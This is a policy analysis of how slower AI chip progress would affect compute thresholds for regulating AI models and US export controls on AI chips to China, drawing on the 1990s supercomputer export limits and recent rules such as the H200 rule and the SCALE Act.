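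Other estimates for training vary widely. The blog post estimates that the core learning algorithm has improved by only about 30% a year since 2018, excluding the adoption of the Transformer design that nearly all language models now use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two- to sixfold a year. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, guesses tenfold, with an 80% interval of twofold to fiftyfold, after including better data and the further training that follows the main run. The highest estimate comes from MIRI, where Barnett works. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls.

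A capability that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today costs $192 million. The table shows how many years it would take, at these rates, before a developer with $1 million could afford to train it.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Chips improve 49% a year | Chips improve 15% a year | Chips stop improving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 8.0 | 13.1 | 20.0 |
| 3-fold | 3.5 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| 10-fold | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
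| 60-fold | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

If better algorithms cut the compute needed by tenfold or more a year, they matter far more than hardware, and a complete halt in chip progress delays the smaller developer by four months at most. At threefold a year the delay is about 15 months, long enough to help a government prepare for the capability to spread. At 1.3-fold it is 12 years. The bottom rows seem more likely than the top one for the total fall in compute, because the 1.3-fold figure leaves out gains from better data. But the evidence for any particular rate is poor, and Ho himself calls it "pretty shoddy".

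One small example suggests that cheaper hardware is a real part of why training costs have fallen. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019, and by early 2026 a hobbyist program called nanochat could train a model to match it for $73. The blog post on this result tentatively divides the 600-fold fall into a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 8 from better data, 5 from better learning algorithms and 2.5 from software better suited to the chips. On a logarithmic scale, hardware accounts for a little over a quarter of the total.

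### Gains that appear only at large scale

The table treats algorithms and chips as independent, but some algorithmic gains may need growing amounts of compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier finding that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern Transformer, replaced its improvements with older versions one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to perform as well. Most changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Together, the changes they tested, including the switch to the Transformer, made training only 7.9 times more efficient at that small scale.

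Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained models of increasing size and found that the Transformer's lead over its predecessor, the LSTM, grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to the typical compute budgets of 2023, they estimated that the switch from LSTMs to early Transformers gave a 352-fold efficiency gain. A better balance between model size and the amount of training data multiplied this gain by 3.7, and also helped more at large scale. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes made up 88% of the 3,360-fold gain that the researchers could reconstruct. For a developer limited to 10¹⁶ operations, total algorithmic progress might have been only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's Law would provide in ten years.

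If that is right, much of what looks like steady invention was developers getting more out of a few old inventions as their budgets grew. Slower growth in compute, whatever its cause, would then slow algorithmic progress as well. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme version of this. The usual model multiplies algorithmic quality *A* by training compute *T* to get capability *C*. The alternative is:

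C = min(A, T) × T

Here better algorithms help only a developer with enough compute to exploit them. While algorithms are ahead of compute, the index *C* equals *T*², the square of training compute. If a halt in hardware progress cut the growth of training compute from 5-fold to 3.5-fold a year, the growth of the index would fall from 25-fold to about 12-fold a year.

The same paper gives a reason to doubt that the future will look like this. Researchers may have found algorithms that favour large scale because growing compute made those the ones worth looking for, and they might look for others if hardware stopped improving. An earlier study also found that only very tight limits on compute would slow algorithmic research dramatically. However, a survey of past advances described in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* found that the largest ones took a great deal of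 compute to develop and validate.

The largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the headline result depends on extending a trend across several orders of magnitude. The experiments also left out data quality and techniques invented since 2023. Ho points out that models improved over the year before he wrote without much growth in training compute, and better data explains this more easily than scale does. It seems reasonable to conclude that a hardware slowdown would slow algorithmic progress somewhat, and that the columns of the table should be further apart than they are, but nobody can yet say by how much.

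### Thresholds as a sign of capability

A compute threshold can cover the models it was meant to cover and still be a poor guide to danger. It would treat OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, the same as GPT-3, from 2020, because the two took about the same amount of compute to train, even though gpt-oss-20b scores far better on a standard test of knowledge. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will fall below the EU's 10²⁵ threshold in about two years, regardless of how fast chips improve.

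Regulators therefore have a reason to raise the threshold, because cheaper computing brings more models over it, and a reason to lower it, because better algorithms make the models below it more dangerous. Barnett recommends lowering the threshold if dangerous models become trainable beneath it. A hardware slowdown would ease only the pressure to raise it. That would make lowering it more practical, since the roughly 15 extra models a year that a tenfold cut brings in, by the earlier rule of thumb, would add to a total that was growing more slowly.

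Many specialists would use compute only to decide which models to examine more closely. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that compute may be most useful as an initial metric. The EU AI Act already allows for this use, since Article 51 also lets the Commission designate a model that used less compute but has equivalent capability or impact. Such a filter can work even if it flags some harmless models, but it fails if dangerous ones routinely fall below the threshold.

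Reasoning models make that more likely, because a training threshold does not count the computation they do before answering. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning was equivalent to as much as a tenfold increase in training compute. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. According to Epoch AI, this was because OpenAI chose to put more effort into the later stages of training a smaller model. CERRE, a Brussels think tank, warned in *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025) that compute thresholds might quickly become a poor proxy for risk.

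Long reasoning is expensive, though, and slower hardware progress would help regulators by keeping it expensive. Barnett notes that if dangerous results require a lot of computation at run time, only large clusters will be able to produce them, and authorities may already be monitoring those. One record score on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning, reportedly cost OpenAI $3,000 in computing. Hardware progress of 49% a year would cut that to about $400 in five years, while static hardware would leave it at $3,000. Better algorithms would lower the cost in both cases, and if they improved threefold a year, the cost would fall to about $12 in five years even on static hardware.

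## What fast hardware progress did to the computer export controls of the 1990s

Compute thresholds for AI models are only a few years old, so nobody has seen how one holds up over a decade of hardware progress, but limits on computer exports have a longer record. In the 1990s, the United States restricted sales of powerful computers to countries such as Russia and China. As ordinary computers rapidly improved, it raised the limit almost a thousandfold within ten years. Faster chips account for much of that rise, but engineers were also learning to combine more of them.

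### A limit that doubled every year

Before the 1990s, supercomputers were easy to track because there were only a few in the world and American firms made almost all of them (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*). Personal computers were harder to track because factories around the world made millions of them. In January 1985, the Commerce Department began lifting controls on them, starting with models that included IBM's PC-XT. It kept separate controls on supercomputers, and had coordinated those controls since 1984 with Japan, the other main producer.

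In 1991 the two governments set the line between ordinary computers and supercomputers at 195 Mtops, or millions of theoretical operations per second. They measured performance with a formula called composite theoretical performance (CTP), which combined the speed of a machine's processors with the length of the numbers they handled, much as TPP does for AI chips. The Cray-1, a supercomputer of the 1970s, had a peak of 160 million operations a second. An H100 performs about five million times as many operations a second as the 1991 limit, though on shorter numbers.

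From 1996 onward, the table shows the limits for civilian buyers in about 50 countries, including Russia, China and India. Military buyers faced a lower limit, initially 2,000 Mtops, until 2000.

| Date of rule or announcement | Licence needed above (Mtops) |
|---|---|
| February 1992 | 195 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
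| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit doubled each year on average, but it stayed at 7,000 for three and a half years and then rose 27-fold in two and a half. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) had already called fixed limits for supercomputers obsolete and suggested indexing them, but officials kept setting them by hand.

Congress slowed the process further in 1997, when it required the President to justify each increase. The same law made exporters report planned sales of computers above a certain performance level, and any rise in that level could not take effect for six months. The level announced in July 1999 took effect in February 2000, just as the Clinton administration announced the next one.

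### What makes a computer controllable

In 1995 the US government commissioned a study of where the limit should be. The study, *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), argued that export controls on computers make sense only if some important military problems require powerful computers, hostile countries have the skills to use them, and authorities can control who gets them. The study was original mainly in how it tested the last of these conditions.

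Goodman and colleagues treated controllability as a matter of degree. A machine that needs liquid cooling and its own power supply is harder to move than a desktop machine. A manufacturer can keep track of a dozen machines but not tens of thousands, and companies' estimates of the practical limit ranged from about 200 to several thousand. Cray delivered its supercomputers directly and sent engineers who maintained them and could see what customers were doing. Workstation makers sold through dealers and often did not know who the final customer was. Price matters because it affects how many machines are sold. A university or corporate department could often buy a machine out of its own budget if it cost less than about half a million dollars.

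Upgrades made the controls even harder to enforce. In 1994 Silicon Graphics sold a machine with two processors for $128,000 and the same model with 18 for $1.2 million. An owner could turn the first into the second by plugging in more boards, without the manufacturer's help or knowledge. *Concerns Over High Performance Computer*, part of a congressional report on China, relays a Defense Department warning that a foreign buyer could declare a machine below the 7,000 limit and later add processors too small to require reporting.

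A workable export limit can be no lower than the performance of the most powerful computer that authorities cannot control. A lower limit costs exporters sales without denying anyone computing power. Goodman and colleagues thought a machine became uncontrollable about two years after its release, once the manufacturer had sold many units and a second-hand market had developed. By that test, the lowest workable limit in mid-1995 was 4,000–5,000 Mtops. They expected it to reach about 7,500 Mtops by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade.

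Military needs set the upper end of the range. Goodman and colleagues asked engineers for the least powerful computer that could do each job, and found a group of important uses starting at about 7,000 Mtops, which the government chose as its 1996 limit. But many uses needed only computers below the floor, which could no longer be controlled. Engineers had designed the F-22 fighter on a Cray rated at 958 Mtops, and the computing power needed to design a working nuclear weapon was also below the floor. Better algorithms kept reducing the computing power these uses required.

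Goodman, Wolcott and Patrick Homer repeated the exercise in 1998. *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* concluded that the controls were "still viable, although much weaker than in the past". They found it increasingly hard to name a use for high-performance computers that was extremely important, that a hostile country would probably pursue, and that export controls could still seriously delay.

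### Why the floor kept rising

The clock rates of ordinary processors rose from about 20 MHz in 1989 to 200–300 MHz in 1995. That is around 50% a year, close to the recent growth in AI chips' price-performance. Only the markets for personal computers and workstations were big enough to repay the billions of dollars it cost to develop and manufacture a new processor. Supercomputer makers therefore began to use the same processors. Cray built its T3D around a chip from the workstation maker DEC, so anyone could buy the processor that did the machine's calculations.

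Manufacturers also put more processors into each machine. Goodman and colleagues found that the performance of multiprocessor workstation-class machines had grown about a hundredfold in three years. The maximum number of processors in such a machine had risen from 2 to 64 over the 1990s, which could account for a 32-fold increase in performance.

By 2002, the growing number of processors per server was raising the export limit far more than faster chips were. The administration justified the August 2000 limit of 28,000 Mtops partly by citing a forthcoming processor rated at 6,100, which manufacturers would sell in four-processor servers. The January 2002 limit reflected a server with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors, each rated at 6,500. The limit had risen almost sevenfold, while the rating of the processor used to justify it had risen by only 7%.

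Countries that could not buy supercomputers could build their own by combining processors. India disliked the price of foreign machines and the conditions attached to them, so its engineers built supercomputers from commercially available processors. Their Param 8600 of 1992 had 64 processors and a peak of 1.5 billion operations a second, which by a rough comparison was nearly eight times the US limit.

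Clusters linked separate computers over a network. A cluster of workstations needed only standard equipment and free software, so it had no part that export controls could restrict. But data moved between its machines 10 to 100 times more slowly than inside a supercomputer. Clusters did well at jobs that split into independent pieces, such as image analysis, and poorly at weather prediction. In 1995 few programs ran much faster on more than about a dozen workstations, and Goodman and colleagues did not use clusters to set the floor for the control threshold.

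### What the auditors found

The General Accounting Office, which audited the government for Congress, called the control system ineffective in *Export Controls* (2000). By then, engineers had built clusters from readily available parts that reached about 70,000 Mtops, two and a half times the limit of 28,000. Officials at Los Alamos National Laboratory told the auditors that people in China and India knew how to build such clusters, though running one was harder than building it.

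GAO also found the measure outdated. It depended heavily on clock rate and did not account for how fast a machine could fetch data from memory, so real performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two. The administration also had not worked out what it was giving up by raising the limit. Its August 2000 report to Congress covered only 22 of 172 known military uses that ran on computers up to the new limit. McLoughlin and Fergusson add that neither law nor regulation defined "widely available" or "controllable", the two concepts the increases depended on.

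Two years later, GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that the limit was rising faster than the market. The administration had justified the limit of 190,000 by saying that ten companies would be selling 32-processor Itanium servers by early 2002. GAO found that only Unisys was producing one in May 2002, and that officials had relied on what the industry told them. The State Department replied that clusters made control futile anyway, but the Defense Department had concluded in October 2001 that a cluster could not match a single large machine. Both departments could be right, since they may have had different computing tasks in mind.

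In April 2006, the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced the measure with adjusted peak performance, which counts additions and multiplications on numbers of at least 64 bits and is expressed in weighted teraflops, or trillions of operations a second. The new formula was better for rating single machines, but it could not stop buyers from linking them. Governments also had to keep raising the limit, and agreed to do so again in December 2009, according to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*.

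### What slower chips would have changed

CEPA's *H200*, a commentary on today's AI chip controls, gives two reasons why the Mtops limits failed. Buyers could combine weaker chips, and steady improvement forced officials to keep updating the limits. Slower progress would have helped mainly with the updating. How long a limit lasts depends on how far above the floor it starts and how fast the floor rises:

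years until the floor reaches the limit = ln(limit ÷ floor) ÷ ln(1 + yearly growth of the floor)

Goodman and colleagues' best estimate of the floor in mid-1995 was 4,200 Mtops. If the floor reached 16,000 by the end of 1999, it would have grown about 35% a year and passed a limit of 7,000 after 1.7 years, in early 1997. At half that growth rate, it would have passed the limit after 3.2 years. Officials did not raise the limit until July 1999, so with slower growth it would have been out of date for less than a year instead of more than two.

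Slower progress would also have kept powerful machines expensive and therefore rarer. By 1995, manufacturers had sold only a few dozen machines near 7,000 Mtops, at several million dollars each. Goodman and colleagues expected the price to fall below a million dollars within one to three years, which would greatly increase demand. If chips had improved more slowly, dealers would still have sold thousands of workstations, but less powerful ones. Fewer machines would also have reached the second-hand market. One supplier told the researchers that customers removed half of its machines within four years.

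However, halving the pace of chip progress would not have halved the growth of the floor, because manufacturers could still have gone from four processors to 32, and users could still have built clusters. They might even have tried harder to combine processors, as Soviet engineers had done because they could not make fast processors.

Slower progress would not have stopped illegal sales either. Russia's nuclear weapons laboratory at Arzamas-16 obtained 16 IBM computers by evading the licence rules, and a Hong Kong dealer allegedly sold a Sun machine to a Chinese military institute without a licence. Slower progress might even have made inspections harder. In January 2002 a Commerce Department official told Congress of a backlog of about 700 inspections, but pointed out that some of the computers were no longer advanced enough to need a licence. With slower progress, more of them would still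 have needed checking.

A slowdown confined to the best computers could have made the controls less useful. Goodman and colleagues thought a limit was viable only if the best computers were well ahead of the most powerful computers that couldn't be controlled. They advised officials to watch for slower improvement in the best computers, because it could mean the gap was narrowing. In 1995 both groups were improving at similar rates, so the gap remained.

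It is also unclear how well the controls worked when powerful computers were rare. Goodman and colleagues thought they had been remarkably effective during the Cold War, with few cases of covert purchase and use. But *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) finds that CoCom, the committee through which Western countries coordinated their controls until 1994, did not keep key technologies from the Soviet Union. That finding covers more than computers, but it is a reason not to expect too much from scarcity alone.

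### Where AI chips differ

The limits of the 1990s applied to whole computers, whose processors were becoming mass-market goods. Today's main limits apply to the chip, so a buyer cannot get around them simply by assembling a large machine from the best chips on the market. Buyers can still combine chips that fall just below the limit. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with US rules, and IFP's *The H20 Problem* warned that the Chinese companies in a planned sale of more than 1.3 million H20s would probably use them in supercomputers. The United States has tried to anticipate this with two measures described in CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, an additional limit on performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip, and a separate test for chips meant for data centres.

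Combining chips works much better for AI than it did for most scientific programs in 1995, because training clusters connect their chips with purpose-built networks. A country with enough weaker chips can therefore do more with them than an owner of linked workstations could, although its cluster would be larger and harder to hide.

A single AI chip is nearly uncontrollable by the standards of 1995, because it is small, sells in large numbers and may pass through several resellers. A frontier training cluster is much easier to control. The supply chain is also narrower than in the 1990s, when dozens of companies sold personal computers, so authorities can count AI chips at the factory even if they later lose track of some.

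For AI chips, the floor depends on gaming cards, smuggled or second-hand chips, and the chips China can make itself. The gap between this floor and Nvidia's best products could persist if progress slowed for both, but it would shrink if progress slowed only for Nvidia's best products.

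## Export limits when the best chips improve slowly

An export limit can be fixed at one performance level, kept some distance below the best American chip, or tied to the best chip the restricted country makes. A government can also limit the number of chips exported. The United States has adopted or debated all of these, and a hardware slowdown would weaken some of them much more than others.

### What the limit is tied to

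The gap that an export limit leaves is the performance of the best chip on the American market divided by that of the best chip a company may export. It changes over time like this:

gap after *t* years = gap today × 2^(*t*/*F*) ÷ 2^(*t*/*R*)

Here *F* is the number of years the best chip takes to double in performance, and *R* is the number of years the export limit takes to double. If the limit is fixed, the last term is 1 and the gap grows at the same rate as the best chip's performance.

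The table applies this over five years. In the fast case, the best chip's performance doubles every 1.43 years, the long-run rate for Nvidia's chips at 16-bit precision. In the slow case, it doubles every four years, close to the recent rate for a single die. The fixed threshold starts equal to the best chip's performance. In the last row, the best American chip starts ten times as fast as the rival's, and the performance of the rival's chips doubles every two years in both cases.

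| Export limit | Gap after five years, fast | Gap after five years, slow | Gain in the best exportable chip, fast | Gain in the best exportable chip, slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed level | 11-fold | 2.4-fold | none | none |
| Best American chip of two years earlier | 2.6-fold | 1.4-fold | 11-fold | 2.4-fold |
| Half the performance of the best American chip | 2-fold | 2-fold | 11-fold | 2.4-fold |
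| 10% above the rival's best chip | 18-fold | 3.8-fold | 5.7-fold | 5.7-fold |

A slowdown narrows the gap under every design except the one that halves performance. This matters most to a government that wants to stay ahead of a rival. A slowdown can help a government that wants to limit a rival's absolute capability, for which the last two columns matter more. With a limit two years behind the best chip, the chips the rival imports would improve 2.4-fold in five years instead of 11-fold.

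Officials could make up for slower progress by setting a lower fixed limit. To reach an 11-fold gap after five slow years, they would have to initially set the limit at about a fifth of the best chip's performance. As with the computer limits of the 1990s, this works only if the rival can't already get better chips elsewhere.

### How wide the gap has been

The US limit of October 2022 covered a chip only if it had both a TPP of at least 4,800 and links to other chips running at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia slowed the links on the A100 and H100 and sold them to China as the A800 and H800, until officials extended the limits to those chips a year later. By 2025 the limits also covered weaker chips with high performance for their area, as *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* sets out. A chip with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 falls outside the limits only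 if it has less than 1.6 points of TPP per square millimetre, which takes at least 1,500 mm² of silicon. That is nearly twice the largest possible die, so a single-die chip has to stay below 2,400, as Nvidia's H20 does with a TPP of about 2,370.

Del Sozzo and colleagues measured the gap by dividing the highest TPP of any Nvidia data-centre chip available in the United States by the highest TPP that Nvidia could export. Under the 2025 limits, the gap between Blackwell Ultra and the H20 was 23.6-fold. In December 2025 the US government agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, and the gap fell to 3.54-fold. The 2022 limits, which allowed exports of the H800, would have left the same gap, because the H800 and the H200 both have the same peak speed as the H100.

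Rubin has since made these figures out of date. With a TPP of 140,000, it is about 8.8 times as fast as the H200 and 59 times as fast as the H20. The gap between the best American chip and the H200 therefore more than doubled within a year, even though officials had not tightened the limit. If the best chip's performance doubled only every four years, the gap would take more than five years to grow that much.

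The size of the gap, however, depends on the measure. At 16 bits, Rubin is only four times as fast as the H200. The gap in memory bandwidth is smaller still, as Rubin has 19,200 gigabytes a second, about three times the 6,500 allowed by the rule on H200 sales. Bandwidth on Nvidia's chips has doubled only every 3.41 years over the long run, so an export limit on memory bandwidth already applies to something close to the slow case. For jobs limited by memory bandwidth, such as much of the work of running large models, a slowdown in TPP would change less than the table suggests.

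Del Sozzo and colleagues also found that Blackwell Ultra gives 5.16 times as much TPP per dollar as the H20 but only 2.57 times as much as the H200. For the same rated performance, a Chinese company that could buy as many H200s as it wanted would therefore pay about two and a half times as much as an American company buying Blackwell Ultra, plus more for electricity and networking. That is a serious handicap, but a company with state support might accept it.

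All these estimates assume that the controls work and that nobody outside their reach sells comparable chips. They also compare single chips, whereas developers care about the performance of a whole cluster.

### The H200 rule

The January 2026 rule, which replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review, limits a chip's memory bandwidth as well as its TPP. A qualifying chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out (Federal Register, 2026). Nvidia therefore can't design a new chip to fit the limits, the way it designed the H800 and H20 to fit earlier ones. The qualifying chips will age, but if progress is slow they will stay useful for years instead of soon becoming unattractive.

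The exporter has to certify that the sale will not delay any American order for its advanced chips or take factory capacity away from products for American customers. An independent American laboratory has to test a sample from each shipment. The buyer must screen its own customers, and the application must list any remote users from China, Russia and six other places. Chinese companies' data centres outside China still face a presumption of denial. The Bureau expected the new policy to add about 100 licence applications a year.

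The rule does not seem to have brought many H200s to China. According to the report relayed by TrendForce, used H200 systems there were worth more after a year of service than when new, which would be odd if buyers could easily import new ones. The rule's supply conditions are one likely reason, since few exporters could honestly promise during the 2026 chip shortage that a sale to China would not delay deliveries to US customers.

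### Staying behind the best American chip

Officials could instead let China buy chips that are always some distance behind the best American ones. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025), argued against two versions of this idea in a letter to the Commerce Secretary. One would sell China the fourth-best American chip, and the other would sell it a chip with half the performance of the best.

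If Nvidia releases one new design a year, its fourth-best chip is three years old. The best chip then has 4.3 times its performance in the fast case and 1.7 times in the slow case. A company could also push a chip down the ranking by releasing a few slightly better models, which would be tempting if real improvements were rare. The half-performance rule avoids both problems, but it never leaves more than a twofold performance gap.

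An export limit with a two-year lag would keep rising at the old, fast rate for two years after progress slowed, because it would still be following chips from before the slowdown. The best chip would improve only slowly over those years, so the gap between it and the limit would shrink from 2.6-fold to 1.4-fold. To restore the old gap, officials would have to lengthen the lag from two years to about five and a half.

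Temporary bans also achieve less when progress is slow. The AI Overwatch Act, a bill before Congress, would write restrictions on selling Blackwell chips to China into law for at least 18 months. According to *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026), a Council on Foreign Relations commentary that favours stronger controls, the bill is one of three export control measures that Congress will probably pass by the end of 2026. Rubin already has 2.5 times the TPP of Blackwell Ultra. Eighteen months later, the best chip would be about 5.2 times as fast as Blackwell Ultra in the fast case and 3.2 times as fast in the slow case. Ending the ban then would let China buy chips much closer to the best available in the slow case than in the fast case.

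### Following China's own chips

Moolenaar objects to limits based on American chips because they rise whenever American chips improve. His letter instead proposed a "rolling technical threshold", under which American companies could sell China only chips marginally better than the best that China makes at a commercially relevant scale. Officials would set the limit from a yearly intelligence assessment of TPP, performance density, the speed of links between chips, and memory bandwidth. The aim is to keep Chinese buyers dependent on American hardware without giving them much that they could not get at home.

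Moolenaar introduced the SCALE Act in April 2026 to put this into law, according to Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar proposes semiconductor controls for exports to China*. The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports Act* (2026) sets the limit at no more than 110% of the best Chinese chip's performance. A Chinese chip counts only if factories in China make enough of it to meet at least a quarter of the demand from China and the other restricted countries. If no chip passes that test, officials must deny every license application. They may also refuse to license a chip below the limit.

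The volume test could matter more than the 110%. Huawei's best chip in 2025, the Ascend 910C, was slightly less capable than the H200, so a limit based on it would allow chips fairly close to the H200. But Moolenaar's letter cites a Commerce Department projection that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025. If that was less than a quarter of demand, a limit based on 2025 production would have been zero. Demand is also hard to estimate for a product that buyers can't legally get. Because a single model has to pass the test, a company that spread its production over several models could fail it even with a large total output.

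If American and Chinese chip progress slowed equally, the gap between them would stay the same under a rolling threshold. If only American progress slowed, the gap would shrink as Chinese chips caught up, and the export limit would rise with them. The exports would add little to China's progress, since officials could not approve a chip more than 10% better than one China already made in volume. A fixed threshold would not preserve the gap either once Chinese chips had passed it. The pace of American progress thus affects the size of the US lead, but hardly affects how much China gains from exports under a rolling threshold.

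The bill would bar officials from lowering the limit from one year to the next unless they identified a specific threat to national security. This clause would work less well in a slowdown. If officials overestimated a Chinese chip's performance by 50%, the limit would stay too high until Chinese chips reached that level, which would take 1.2 years if their performance doubled every two years and 2.3 years if it doubled every four.

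### Caps on quantity

A limit on each chip's performance still lets a buyer accumulate weaker chips. Moolenaar warned of "death by a thousand sub-threshold chips", and the gap between the export limit and the best chips determines how many that takes. If the limit has not changed for five years, a rival that wants to match 100,000 of the best chips with the best ones it may import needs about 1.1 million in the fast case and about 240,000 in the slow case. At 700 watts per chip, the same as an H100, the larger cluster uses about 790 megawatts before cooling and the smaller one about 170. The smaller cluster is cheaper and easier to hide. These figures are too low in both cases because a large cluster of weak chips rarely performs as well as its rating suggests, but the ratio between them should be roughly right.

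Moolenaar therefore wanted to limit China's total computing power, from both imported and Chinese-made chips, to 10% of the American total. Under the stricter SCALE Act, officials would deny a licence by default if it would raise the restricted countries' AI hardware, including hardware their companies rent abroad, above 5% of the amount in the United States.

A cap on China's total computing power, set for example at a tenth of the American total, applies to old and new chips alike, so it does not depend on how fast chips improve. But export officials control only the exports they license. If Chinese factories or smugglers supplied more than the cap allows, China would exceed it even if officials refused every licence.

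The H200 rule uses a much looser cap. Nvidia may ship China no more than half as many H200s as it has shipped to customers in the United States. Another company's qualifying chip, such as AMD's MI325X, would have a separate allowance. This cap works best when progress is fast, because American customers soon stop buying the H200 and the allowance stops growing. In a slowdown they would keep buying older designs, so the number Nvidia could send to China would keep rising. The SCALE Act has a similar condition for each product, but its 5% limit would still apply.

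### Renting chips abroad

Until late 2026, Chinese companies could rent chips abroad that they were not allowed to buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has restricted this since 19 November. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide significant computing power to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries, or to their foreign subsidiaries. Officials decide case by case. Data centres that already had such customers must get a licence within 90 days or face restrictions on future exports. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the software that online shops and social media use to choose what to show people.

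The rule sets the limit at a combined TPP of 12 million, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That equals about 760 H100s, or 86 Rubins, which would fill little more than one rack. At typical efficiency, 760 H100s would take about 13 months to complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold, and more than ten years to complete one of 10²⁶.

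This limit applies to total performance, so better chips do not let a customer rent more computing power. The allowance would cover about eight of the best chips after five more years of fast progress, or about 36 after five slow years. Better algorithms would weaken the limit, as they do training thresholds. If algorithms improve threefold a year, then a year from now a customer will be able to match that 13-month run in about four months.

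A Chinese developer could try to rent just under the limit from several providers. The rule adds data centres together only if they are networked to share work as a single system. Splitting work between unconnected sites would suit experiments or running finished models better than a large training run in which all the chips constantly exchange data. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider whether to separate the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

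The rule also covers changes of use. A data centre that starts serving Chinese customers above the limit needs a licence at that point, even if it bought its chips years earlier or second-hand. The longer chips stay in use, the more time there is for such a change.

Moolenaar's 2025 letter had been more permissive about renting. He wanted Chinese customers to have remote access to the same chips they could buy, partly because a cloud company can check its customers, log their work and stop a frontier training run. Cutting off that access gives up some of this oversight. SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese laboratories may now train models at home and run them overseas, according to AIAIAI.FYI's news digest *SemiAnalysis* (2026). SemiAnalysis has also counted $12.58 billion of cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled after the rule came out. If training moves to China, foreign inspectors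 will see less of it, and smuggled chips will be worth more there.

### Diversion

At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export controls and was strengthening its safeguards. He also blamed a "very complicated" supply chain (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*, 2026).

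Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that investigators suspect of diverting chips to China. McGuire's account of how it got its chips draws partly on reporting by the *New York Times*. In October 2023 the Commerce Department extended its controls to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. Three weeks later, a newly registered Singapore company took over Megaspeed, and within four days Nvidia certified it as a cloud provider. It had no customers and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then won a commitment from the Chinese company Alibaba, raised billions of dollars and spent them on AI chips, which sellers could supply without a licence because Megaspeed was Singaporean on paper.

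Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it. One of them may have been Aivres, the American affiliate of a blacklisted Chinese server maker. US rules do not prohibit sales to Chinese companies inside the United States, so Aivres could buy chips without a licence. Huang told senators that he had not known at the time that Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that he could not answer for his customers' customers. He did not tell the senators how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, though they asked repeatedly.

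More than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China in total, according to SemiAnalysis data reported by AIAIAI.FYI. That would be roughly a million chips if they were all H100s and each needed about twice its rated 700 watts once servers and cooling are included. The mix of chips is unknown, so this only indicates the scale. Nvidia now ships about as much computing power as a million H100s in Rubin racks every two months.

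In a slowdown, smuggled chips, like stockpiled ones, would keep more of their value relative to the best new chips. An H100 now has about a ninth of Rubin's TPP. If the best chip's performance had doubled only once since 2022, an H100 would have half the best chip's TPP, and a million H100s would be a much larger part of what the United States was trying to keep from China.

The November rule addresses some of these routes. It requires a licence to export chips to Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries, unless the chips are going to an American company and the exporter reports the sale. The Commerce Department says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or tighter controls. McGuire welcomes the rule but thinks more work is needed.

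### Whether any gap lasts

Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that export controls can keep a rival behind for long. Their main example is Britain, which during the industrial revolution restricted exports of textile machinery and the knowledge to build it. Manufacturers in the United States and continental Europe got the technology anyway, and Britain abolished the restrictions in the mid-nineteenth century. Controls also give the rival a reason to find substitutes. DeepSeek reportedly trained its models on a few thousand H800s and adapted its software to the slow links between them. Del Sozzo and colleagues think investing in new technology protects a lead better than controls do.

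A hardware slowdown would weaken that advice too. The leader can stay ahead of a rival through research only if research still brings large improvements. If each new generation were barely better than the last, the United States would have trouble keeping its lead by either method.

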